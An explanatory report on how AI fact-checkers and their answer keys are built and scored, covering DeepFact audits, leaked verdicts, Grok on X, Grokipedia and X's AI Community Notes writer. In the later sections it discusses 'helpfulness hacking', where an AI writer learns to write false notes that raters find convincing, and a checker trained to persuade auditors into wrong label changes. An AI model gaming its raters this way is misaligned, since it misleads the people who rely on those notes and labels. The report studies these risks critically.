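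The bias is worst for true-or-false claims, where there is only one way to be wrong. A FrontierMath answer may be a huge number or a complicated formula, so a model and a mathematician will rarely arrive at the same wrong one by accident. They still could if both used the same tempting but mistaken method, or if the model had seen the answer key. With coding tests, the equivalent of a shared error is an incomplete repair that passes a lax test. The reviews of SWE-bench Pro suggest such tests are fairly common.

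### Experts as auditors

Epoch and OpenAI each audited a finished benchmark. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* argues that revision should never stop, and gives a plain account of a method called audit-then-score. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, set it out in full:

1. Experts label a set of claims and write down their reasons.
2. An AI checker labels the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
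3. An auditor, who may be an expert or another AI system, compares the two cases and changes the label if the checker's is stronger.
4. The team then scores the checker against the revised key.

The claims came from long research reports that AI systems had written after searching the literature. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists, who each proposed questions in areas where they had published as first author. Each specialist then chose the three they felt surest about from the six reports generated in reply. The researchers hid some claims whose answers they already knew among the claims to be checked. Most of these contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect.

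Working alone, the experts correctly judged 60.8% of the hidden claims. They then audited three AI checkers in turn, each stronger than the last, and the experts' accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The first pass took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the last audit took less than 6%.

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 had planted errors, so somebody who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The experts mainly erred by accepting too many claims, and a checker that keeps raising objections is well suited to correcting that. The set had only 23 true claims, so the test gives much weaker evidence about how often objections lead experts to reject true claims. The experts also reviewed the disputed claims a second time, which might have helped a little even without AI.

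Still, the paper has unusually good evidence on what people do with an AI's verdict in view. It gives the percentage of hidden claims that followed each path from the expert's first answer, through the AI checker's, to the expert's final one. The percentages fit the first audit round, and they convert to these counts:

| Expert at first | AI checker | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
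| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The experts changed their answer in 32 of the 40 cases where the checker was right and they had been wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 cases where the checker was wrong and they had been right. So they were weighing the evidence. With the checker's help, the experts' labels were 80% accurate, compared with 61% for the experts alone and 73% for the checker alone.

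The same counts show the bias from checking only disagreements. If claims count only as supported or unsupported, which is how the paper scores its checkers, this checker agreed with the experts' original labels on 80 of the 143 claims (56%). After the audit, it agreed on 116 (81%). Its true accuracy was 73%, so the original labels understated its accuracy by 17 points and the revised labels overstated it by 8.

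The revised labels were also less independent of the checker. The checker had shared 16 of the experts' 56 original mistakes, or 29%. The audit left 28 mistakes, and the checker shared 20 of those, or 71%. Labels like these are better than the old ones for most purposes, but they provide less evidence of what is wrong with that particular checker. The original labels contradicted the checker on 23 of its 39 mistakes, and the revised ones on 19.

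This affects the paper's main comparison, in which the team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark and the best rival scored 69.1%. Versions of DeepFact-Eval had been the challenger in two of the three audits, while most rivals were never challengers. Huang and colleagues explain that they ran no further audits because no rival had beaten DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. That result is decent evidence that DeepFact-Eval is the best of the group, since the researchers had fixed the answers to those claims without reference to any checker's verdicts. But the 14-point gap on the benchmark may somewhat overstate its lead.

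The team also ran DeepFact-Eval on older collections of checked claims and audited the cases where it disagreed with the existing labels. After the audits, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench, where people relabelled the disputed claims blind. Many of the old labels were probably wrong or ambiguous. But the audits covered only disagreements, so by the rule above the higher figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates.

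Huang and colleagues plan to let AI auditors handle most future revisions. In their tests, an AI system auditing another's verdicts produced more accurate labels than the audited system did alone. They acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the reasoning style of the systems that revise it, and propose a new expert audit whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. The hidden claims seem the more important safeguard, since no challenger can change their answers by arguing against them.

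### Raters who consult a language model

Huang and colleagues knew when their experts had seen an AI's verdict, but people who hire crowd workers often don't know whether the workers have used AI. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and two co-authors asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. From the workers' keystrokes and the wording of their summaries, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at about 30% when workers received no instructions about using one. Asking workers not to use a model and disabling copy and paste cut the share by about half.

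Both studies concern writing, and the models of the time were far weaker than today's. Ticking a box takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less reason to give the task to a model. On the other hand, models now give better answers, and their use is harder to detect. The 30% figure therefore can't be treated as a measurement for labelling.

It does show how much a minority could matter. Suppose three randomly chosen raters label each claim and 30% of raters copy the same model's answer. At least two of the three will be copying with probability

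0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216

On about 22% of claims, then, the majority label is the model's answer, though it is recorded as the result of three human votes. The usual quality checks would not reveal this, because copying raises kappa, the measure of agreement between annotators, and annotators who copy the model pass the gold set as often as the model would. If a company later tested this model against those labels, the score would partly measure the model's agreement with its own answers.

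### Labels made with a suggestion in view

Many teams openly show raters a machine's suggested label, hoping to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice on subjective tasks in a preregistered experiment with 410 people and more than 7,000 labels. Some saw suggestions from a language model and others worked without them.

The AI suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People tended to accept them, which changed the labels a good deal. When the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate language models, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

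Suppose a model agrees with unassisted raters on 70 of 100 posts. If raters who see the model's suggestions adopt half of the 30 they would otherwise have disagreed with, agreement rises to 85 even though the model has not improved.

The experts in *DeepFact* resisted most of the bad advice they got, probably as much because of the task as because of who they were. An auditor can check a claim about the literature against a paper, which either supports it or doesn't. When readers disagree about whether a post is misleading or merely clumsy, a rater has no comparable source to check the model's suggestion against. The suggestion might still improve the label, for example by pointing out a reading that a tired rater had missed. But higher agreement with the model can't show that labels improved, because agreement would rise whether or not they did.

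### Criteria that shift as people read

Reading model outputs can also change raters' standards, even when they see no suggested verdict. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic graders. The tool proposed criteria, had the user mark some outputs as good or bad, and picked the graders that best matched those marks. The practitioners often found out what they wanted by grading, a process the paper calls criteria drift. They added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted old criteria to fit what the model tended to do.

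Some of the change in the human reference is healthy, because people can't write a rule against a fault they haven't imagined. A rater who has read 200 outputs may also understand the task better than one who has read 10.

Reading outputs can change a rater's standard, and those outputs come from the system under test. Suppose the company asks for explanations of why a claim is false and requires each one to name a source. The model nearly always writes "official records" without saying which. After 50 of these, a rater may start to accept "official records" as a source. The pass rate then goes up, and a rival model that names the exact document gets no advantage from doing so. If the rater had started with the rival's outputs, the rule might have become stricter instead. If the company keeps both the early and late labels, its answer key also mixes two standards, and a difference between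 two models' scores may only reflect when raters graded them.

The study was small and qualitative, so it shows that drift happens but not how much it changes a typical score. A team could measure that with little extra work by mixing some of the first day's outputs back into the last day's batch.

### When the AI argues its case

In audit-then-score, an AI system suggests a label and writes an argument for changing the answer key to match. The auditor accepts whichever case is stronger. This works as long as the stronger case is usually the correct one, but language models have become very good at arguing, so they may persuade the auditor to accept a wrong change.

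In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Neither comparison involved checking facts for an answer key. Somebody deciding whether to give to a charity has no reference document, and an AI checker that reports its evidence is not necessarily trying to win. The closest direct evidence is still the 23 cases in *DeepFact* where the checker was wrong and the expert had been right. The checker prevailed in only 4 of them, but it ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, and nobody had trained it to get its revisions accepted. A developer whose checker scores higher each time an auditor accepts a revision has a reason to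 train it that way.

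## Automated fact-checkers and the sources they rely on

The AI checkers in *DeepFact* worked on scientific claims, and specialists could overrule them. Automated fact-checkers check claims about politics and the news, using whatever evidence a web search returns. Developers usually score these systems against journalists' published verdicts, which are on the same web that the systems search.

### From a post to a verdict

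Nakov and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, survey software for the different stages of a fact-checker's work. For the post about 41,212 votes and 40,900 registered voters, an automated check would go roughly like this:

1. The system picks out a claim that evidence could settle. "Officials counted 41,212 votes" qualifies. "Draw your own conclusions" doesn't, although that may be the part that misleads people.
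2. It looks for an earlier fact-check of the same claim.
3. It searches for other evidence, such as the county's tally sheet or a local news report.
4. It compares the claim with each document and decides whether the document supports or contradicts it.
5. It combines these results into a verdict, and may write an explanation.

In *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (2019), Miranda, Vlachos and colleagues gave journalists an early system that retrieved evidence, compared it with the claim and returned a verdict. The verdicts were right 58% of the time, and 59% of the evidence was relevant. Today a language model with a search tool can do all of this in seconds, and its explanation will read well whether or not it found the right documents.

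### Journalists' verdicts as the answer key

Professional fact-checkers do much the same work by hand. According to *From Articles to Premises* (2026), they gather evidence for and against a claim, reach a verdict, and publish an article that explains the evidence and the verdict. Most decide with colleagues, and in *Show Me the Work* (2025) one Polish fact-checker says that agreement among colleagues lowers the risk of bias.

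Researchers then use the published verdicts as labels. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 language models had to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated more than 6,000 claims over 18 years. The models chose among six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". To score well, a model has to distinguish "Mostly False" from "False" the way PolitiFact does. Some organisations, including Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, instead write verdicts of a sentence or more, which don't convert neatly into labels.

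The choice of claims also affects the score. Fact-checkers mostly go looking for falsehoods, so true claims are rare in their archives. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count in which "True" and "Mostly True" verdicts made up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those from Snopes, another American fact-checker. On a collection like PolitiFact's, a system can be far too suspicious and still look good. Suppose it catches 95% of false claims but also calls 40% of true claims false. If 11% of the test claims are true and the rest are false, its accuracy is

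0.89 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.60 = 91%

If half the claims are true, the same system's accuracy is 77.5%.

When two organisations check the same claim, their verdicts almost never conflict. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had rated. After the researchers allowed for minor differences in rating, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023) attributes that conflict to PolitiFact's reading of "anyone" as "any American". Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post on false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. The two never disagreed about the overall verdict, but they agreed only moderately about how deceptive a statement was.

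Fact-checkers agree less under stricter comparisons. A study by Chloe Lim, summarised in Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*, found only 77 statements that both PolitiFact and the Post had checked. They gave the same rating to 49 and close ratings to 22, which is 92% agreement if close ratings count and 64% if they don't. Wack and Warren report that three fact-checkers hired by researchers to rate 188 posts from X agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. For *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts verified claims such as one about what "most states" openly say of the UN Security Council, and their agreement was 0.39 on a scale similar to kappa's.

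Part of the gap comes from how strictly each study counts agreement. But Snopes and PolitiFact also choose claims they expect to be able to settle, and each can read the other's article before publishing its own. Their near-perfect agreement is therefore probably a poor guide to how reliably fact-checkers would agree on a label for an arbitrary post.

Sometimes the experts are wrong. *NewsBench*'s senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had flagged as false and other experts had marked true. In 60% of these, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in some identifiable way. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. This was another audit of disagreements only, so it would have missed any errors that the judge and the experts shared.

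### Copying the answer

It is sensible for an automated fact-checker to look for an earlier fact-check when informing somebody, but in a test of the system this amounts to looking up the answer. Researchers call this leakage, and Glockner and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, tried to detect it automatically. They counted a piece of evidence as leaked if its web address was on a list or its wording matched certain patterns. The method produced false alarms, such as flagging a text about infected oranges from Libya for a claim that Cadbury's chocolate eggs contained HIV-positive blood.

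A model may still see the verdict on a claim after the claim's own fact-check is removed from the search results. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out that another organisation may have checked the same claim, or other sites may have repeated the verdict. The model may also have read the fact-check in training, which no search filter can undo. PolitiFact's ratings in the Stanford test go back 18 years, so the 15 models had probably seen many of them. They still struggled, which suggests that having read a verdict in training helps less than having it in the text supplied with the claim. Curated evidence helped the models, but if it included PolitiFact's own articles, they were partly repeating PolitiFact's verdicts.

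Full Fact has come closest to measuring the effect in ordinary use. In February 2026 it began asking several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutral question about each claim it was checking, just before publishing its fact-check and again afterwards. In five months it identified 39 major errors, listing 33 from before publication and 6 from after.

Several models labelled a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real, but all of them corrected their answers once the fact-check was online. Grok gave the right answer about a fake image of burning ambulances, citing Full Fact's article. But two Gemini models continued to label an AI-generated picture of the Earth as real. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly wrote that he wasn't the mayor.

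Anyone who asked only the second time would have concluded that the chatbots were much better fact-checkers. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 33 to 6. Other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some errors would have disappeared by chance. Calculating an error rate from the 39 errors would also require the number of questions.

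The companies raised other objections. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used a developer's interface, which differs from the ChatGPT most people use, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date. These objections are relevant to how many errors a typical user would see, but they matter less for the before-and-after comparison, provided the models stayed the same.

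The arithmetic of leakage is simple:

score = share of claims with a leaked verdict × accuracy at copying + share without one × unaided accuracy

If the verdicts for 60% of the test claims have leaked, and a system copies them with 98% accuracy but judges only 65% of the other claims correctly, it scores 85% on the test. It will be right 65% of the time on new rumours that nobody has checked yet.

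### "@grok is this true?"

Many people on X ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about rumours that are only hours old. A user who tags Grok under a post gets a public reply within seconds. "Is this true?" was the most common message to the bot in its first six months on X, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok or the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used a language model to classify 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages from spring 2025, and it classified 17.8% as attempts to verify something. They also report that 76.8% of users called on Grok just once,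 though in a random sample of exchanges many occasional users will look like one-time users. The replies seldom reached a large audience.

Renault and his co-authors' estimates of Grok's accuracy changed as they revised their study. In an earlier version, Grok's bot agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of ratings for a sample of 100 posts, clearly less than the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. In the later version, which Wack and Warren cite and which covers the 188 posts mentioned above, the figures are 57.9% and 59.3%, so Grok agreed with a professional about as often as another professional did. But when the professionals differ this much, the test can hardly distinguish a good fact-checker from a mediocre one.

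Estimates of how often the two bots give the same answer also differ. The earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?* reports 52.6% agreement, with flat contradictions on 13.6% of posts. Wack and Warren asked Perplexity about posts from early 2026 on which Grok had given a clear verdict. Among the claims that Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Much of the difference is probably because Wack and Warren left out the middling verdicts.

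Even so, the two systems contradicted each other on about 18% of those claims. One of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates average at least 9%. They may also share errors on the other 82%, since both search the same web.

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a false story claimed that flight-tracking data showed China flying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 11 chatbots on the story six days after it first appeared, and six repeated it as fact. On X, the Grok and Perplexity bots both confirmed it, and Perplexity's cited "multiple credible reports". DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's wider trouble checking claims about the war. The war came soon after Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the US with notes written by users.

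Grok's answers also typically refer to unnamed reports. In Wack and Warren's data, as classified by a language model, 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Readers who want to verify an answer therefore usually have no specific source to check.

Wack and Warren also found that Grok labelled 51.4% of the posts true, among those it labelled either true or false. If that is roughly right, people on X doubt true posts about as often as false ones. A system tuned on PolitiFact's archive, where true claims are rare, would be badly prepared for these posts.

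In a survey experiment by Renault and his colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which model had answered, their reactions to Grok split along party lines. This is understandable because Grok's owner can change its instructions, a practice that the director of the International Fact-Checking Network criticised in Dawn (2025).

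### An encyclopedia that Grok wrote and checked

A link in an answer would help only if it led to an independent source, and some of the pages that chatbots cite are now written by other chatbots. The largest example is Grokipedia, which xAI launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. According to Fortune (2025), Musk said that Grok takes a source such as a Wikipedia page, works out "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrites it. The articles are labelled "Fact-checked by Grok", so the same model writes and checks them.

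For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia within days of its launch. They found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were close to the originals. Some articles without the notice were also copies, including one on an Indian power station that kept Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

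Grok's articles cited worse sources when they differed more from Wikipedia. Among articles without the notice, 11.7% cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. The blacklist is Wikipedia's own standard, which Musk rejects, but reliability scores that combine several outside ratings showed the same pattern. Tuquero (2025), writing for PolitiFact in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, also found that the site borrowed heavily from Wikipedia and that its sourcing was less careful.

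The evidence on academic sources is mixed. Nineteen of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. But *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorted the citations in matched articles and found that academic work and journalism made up smaller shares on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Both findings can be true because the 100 most-cited sites supply only about a quarter of Grokipedia's citations.

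Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 1,050 citations of users' conversations with Grok. One conversation is cited in the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, to support a sentence about public trust after a food contamination scandal. It began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer ended with a warning that some of the dirt was solid and some speculative, but the encyclopedia left the warning out.

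Grok also came to run the editing of Grokipedia. Readers can suggest changes, and Grok decides on them. By February 2026 it was also making most of the suggestions and approving them itself, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports. Grok then stopped reviewing suggestions. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, noticed that the article on SpaceX still didn't mention the company's stock market flotation in June. They examined more than 34,000 pages and found 13,002 suggestions waiting and no decisions after late April. None of the roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April had changed.

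That August report is now out of date. Grokipedia has started accepting edits again and has a new design, according to ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026). But for roughly three months or more, any chatbot that consulted the site got information last updated in April.

### Which chatbots cite it

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that Ahrefs, a firm that analyses web traffic, found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts. That is 1.9% of the answers, compared with about 21% for English Wikipedia. Ahrefs also found Grokipedia in about 8,600 answers from Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft's Copilot and only two from Perplexity, so it is very unlikely to be the reason Perplexity so often agrees with Grok.

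Another firm, Profound, put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's citations at 0.01% to 0.02% a day. Ahrefs counted answers and Profound counted citations, but an answer doesn't usually have a hundred citations, so the firms must also have looked at very different questions. In a later count, which DiResta and Robertson cite, Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia across several AI systems. All these figures suggest that Grokipedia is a minor source, but they don't show how often the cited pages were wrong.

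A small test by The Guardian, reported in The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source multiple times*, found an error that had passed from one AI system to another. GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, and in one answer it repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness. Claude had also cited the site. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects, where fewer other sources would contradict a mistake, but not when the testers tried to get it to repeat misinformation about the January 6 insurrection.

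### The old loop and the new one

People were making circular citations long before chatbots. An *xkcd* comic strip named the practice "citogenesis". Someone adds an invented claim to Wikipedia, a hurried writer copies it into an article, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the article as the source. Other writers can now repeat the claim with what looks like good support. Triedman and Mantzarlis had the strip in mind when they suggested that Grokipedia may be engaging in "LLM auto-citogenesis", in which a model's answers to users become sources for an encyclopedia that the same model writes.

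The human loop requires at least two people to fail to check the claim, and it can be traced. Wikipedia keeps a public, dated record of every edit, so a suspicious reader can discover that a sentence is older than the article it cites. Grokipedia's record is less dependable. DiResta and Robertson found that after a mass rewrite in March 2026, its log showed many previously accepted edits as rejected, although several of them seemed to be in the article.

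The new loop is also faster, but researchers have measured only parts of it. Based on Triedman and Mantzarlis's totals, Grokipedia's 1,050 citations of Grok's conversations make up about one in 40,000 of its citations, and nobody has counted how many of those conversations were wrong. Other chatbots do cite Grokipedia, and in at least one case a chatbot repeated a false claim from it. Critics fear a larger problem, that models will keep citing and learning from one another's output until an error looks well established. None of these studies traces a single error from a chatbot's answer to a web page, then into a second chatbot's answer and on to another page.

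Full Fact's list would be a good place to start, because it gives 33 errors that chatbots made before the correction was online. Researchers could look for the same errors on Grokipedia and other AI-written pages, and check which chatbots now cite those pages.

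## Community Notes on X, where AI writes and people rate

Community Notes is the program through which X adds corrections to posts. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to all its users only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Grok's replies on X, by contrast, appear without anyone approving them first. Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them.

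An obvious remedy for circular checks is to let AI write and have people judge. X is trying this with Community Notes, in what Indicator calls the world's largest live experiment in automated fact-checking. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite a study which found that reposts of a misleading post drop by 46% once it has a note.

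### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

If a simple majority decided, whichever side had more raters could publish its own notes and bury the other side's. The bridging algorithm tries to separate how helpful a note is from how well it suits one side. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of it. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and the algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

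r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more generous this user is than others. The user's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, and a note gets Helpful status if its i_n passes a threshold.

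The algorithm searches for the numbers that best fit the whole record of ratings. The viewpoint term closely matches political leaning, even though the algorithm is given no information about who is on the left or the right.

Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Sixteen have a viewpoint of +1, four have a viewpoint of −1, and for simplicity μ + i_u is 0.4 for everyone.

| | "Helpful" among the 16 | "Helpful" among the 4 | Overall | Slant f_n | Score i_n |
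|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 | 0 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Note B | 12 | 3 | 75% | 0 | 0.35 |

For note A, 0.4 + i_n + f_n must equal 1 on one side and 0.4 + i_n − f_n must equal 0 on the other, so i_n is 0.10 and f_n is 0.50. For note B, both sides average 0.75, so the note has no slant and i_n is 0.35. Note A has more votes, but the algorithm attributes most of its support to its slant.

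This leaves out a penalty that pulls every i_n towards zero. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the penalty stays the same size while the evidence from ratings grows, so a note with few ratings scores low however good they are. If the penalty had a weight of 5, note B's score after *n* similar ratings would be 0.35 × *n* ÷ (*n* + 5), which is 0.18 after 5 ratings and 0.32 after 50. In practice, a note needs at least 10 ratings to become Helpful and at least 5 to become Not Helpful. Until it reaches either status, it stays at "Needs More Ratings".

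The formula does not take into account whether a note is true. Note A would score 0.10 even if it were true and the four raters who rejected it were mistaken, and note B would still score 0.35 if it were false but sounded right to both sides.

### Training AI on what raters like

In a 2025 paper, Li and colleagues, some of whom work at X, argued for the present division of labour, in which people and AI systems propose notes into one pool and only people rate them. They argued that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them.

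It also proposed using the ratings to train the writers, which it called "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A second model learns to predict how different kinds of user would rate a draft. The software uses these predictions to calculate the draft's expected i_n, and training rewards the writer for drafts with a higher expected i_n. This would teach a writer that kept producing notes like A to produce notes like B.

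That is an improvement if it means dropping insults and adding sources, but the paper names four risks. People may lose interest in writing notes when machines write so many, raters may get more notes than they can handle, and the notes may converge on a bland style that the paper calls "optimally inoffensive". The fourth risk, and the most important here, is "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI writer might learn to write false notes that raters find convincing.

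The usual measure of success would not reveal this. Suppose an AI writer proposes 100 notes, 90 of them true, and raters approve 30% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. X shows 28 notes, and 27 of them (96%) are true. If the writer then learns to make its false notes as convincing as its true ones, X shows 30 notes, and 27 of them (90%) are true. The writer's success rate rises from 28% to 30% because it has become better at misleading people.

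### Inside the Community Writer

X runs an AI writer of its own, the Community Writer, and its engineers published the design in September 2026. Miller and colleagues froze the system from 2 to 29 June 2026 to measure it. It worked like this:

1. **Choosing posts.** X sorts posts into four overlapping feeds by how much its users seem to want a note, counting formal requests and replies such as "@grok is this true?" The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,400. A model then predicts which posts will end up with a Helpful note, based on their text, their authors' history and the attention they are getting.
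2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok research the post on the web and on X, and either can decline to write. One is a general model. X trained the other on Community Notes data, so that it would write what people had found helpful. Each can produce up to three drafts.
3. **Filtering.** A small model trained on past ratings picks the best draft from each version. Another version of Grok predicts whether raters will approve it, and a further check compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. If the post has pictures or video, a separate filter compares them with screenshots of the pages the note cites.
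4. **Rating.** Volunteers see the surviving notes, with a label that identifies them as AI-generated.
5. **Deleting and revising.** Every 60 seconds, another model looks at the ratings so far, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and deletes notes that seem unlikely to become Helpful. It can do this after only three ratings if it is confident enough. The software also gives some posts a second try after 45 minutes, and may propose a revised note after one hour and again after three.

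Parts of this process use evidence, since the writers search for sources and the screenshot filter can catch a note that cites the wrong video. But X trained most of the other models to predict raters' approval. Dietz thought developers could build an AI judge, but not a human assessor, into their systems. The Community Writer contains the nearest substitute for a human assessor, a set of models trained to imitate the raters.

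The imitation is far from perfect, which is reassuring. Raters give Helpful status to only about one in eleven of the notes that pass this filtering, so their verdict still provides independent information.

### What the raters never saw

In June, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using 22% of all ratings. Part of that efficiency comes from early deletion. When the software withdraws a note after three bad ratings, volunteers, whose time is the scarcest resource in the system, don't use any more of it on that note. The 22% therefore reflects early deletion as well as the quality of the notes.

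Miller and colleagues give figures for each feed and for the retries and revisions. Added up, they come to this:

| Stage | Posts | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The software drafted a note | 239,850 | |
| It submitted a note to raters | 40,050 | 16.7% |
| The note became Helpful | 3,637 | 9.1% |

There were fewer than 239,850 different posts, because a post that appeared in two feeds, or that the software tried twice, can count more than once. In about 200,000 of the cases, or five out of six, the software wrote a draft that no volunteer ever saw.

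The software also passed over many posts before drafting any notes. In the largest feed, the model that chooses posts dropped about 566,000 of 683,000, including some that deserved a note. The feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a Helpful note, but only 55.8% remained after the model's selection. These figures don't count dropped posts that deserved a note but never got one from a person.

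Some filtering is unavoidable, since the volunteers can't keep up with the notes they already get, and most of the 200,000 drafts were probably poor or unnecessary. But a model that filters drafts by predicted approval will learn to reject those on subjects that split raters along party lines, including the true ones.

### X among the crowd

X argues in its defence that people keep the final say. Miller and colleagues write that people remain the "ultimate authority of Community Notes". Every note needs ratings from people, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and anyone can inspect the scoring code and the data. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as outside developers and has the same limits.

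DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis are less convinced in *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026). In September, six accounts that ran on the Community Writer produced more than 90% of all AI-written notes and 55% of all Helpful notes. Outsiders had not known that these accounts belonged to X. When Indicator found in May that eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of the visible notes, it said power was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Community Notes was meant to stop X from deciding what counts as misinformation, and DiResta and Mantzarlis think the company has taken much of that power back.

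They don't find that X's notes are better. About 9% are rated Helpful, counting deleted notes, which is similar to other leading bots and worse than some of the most prolific people. X's advantages are access and scale. Its engineers can use Grok and X's data for free, while outsiders have to pay. Mahadevan adds in *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers* that no other model can read the full thread under a post the way Grok can. Of the 65 accounts that had begun qualifying as AI writers, 32 went on to publish notes and 19 were still active, according to X's engineers.

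Each AI account also has a daily quota, which depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) ÷ all its notes

An account with a 10% hit rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% hit rate may submit the maximum of 500. The Community Writer submitted about 1,400 a day in June, which was possible only because X runs several accounts.

The raters have a veto over each note but don't choose which notes reach them. They can still write notes where the AI hasn't. Among posts with a Helpful note in June, 30% had no AI-written note, and another 42% had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues conclude that people saw the AI's note on the latter posts, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. It is also possible that no human writer noticed those posts.

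X says that AI writing comes on top of human writing, and that the number of Helpful notes per day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Combined with DiResta and Mantzarlis's figure, this suggests a less happy picture. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the Helpful notes, everyone else wrote 45%, and

0.45 × 1.86 = 0.84

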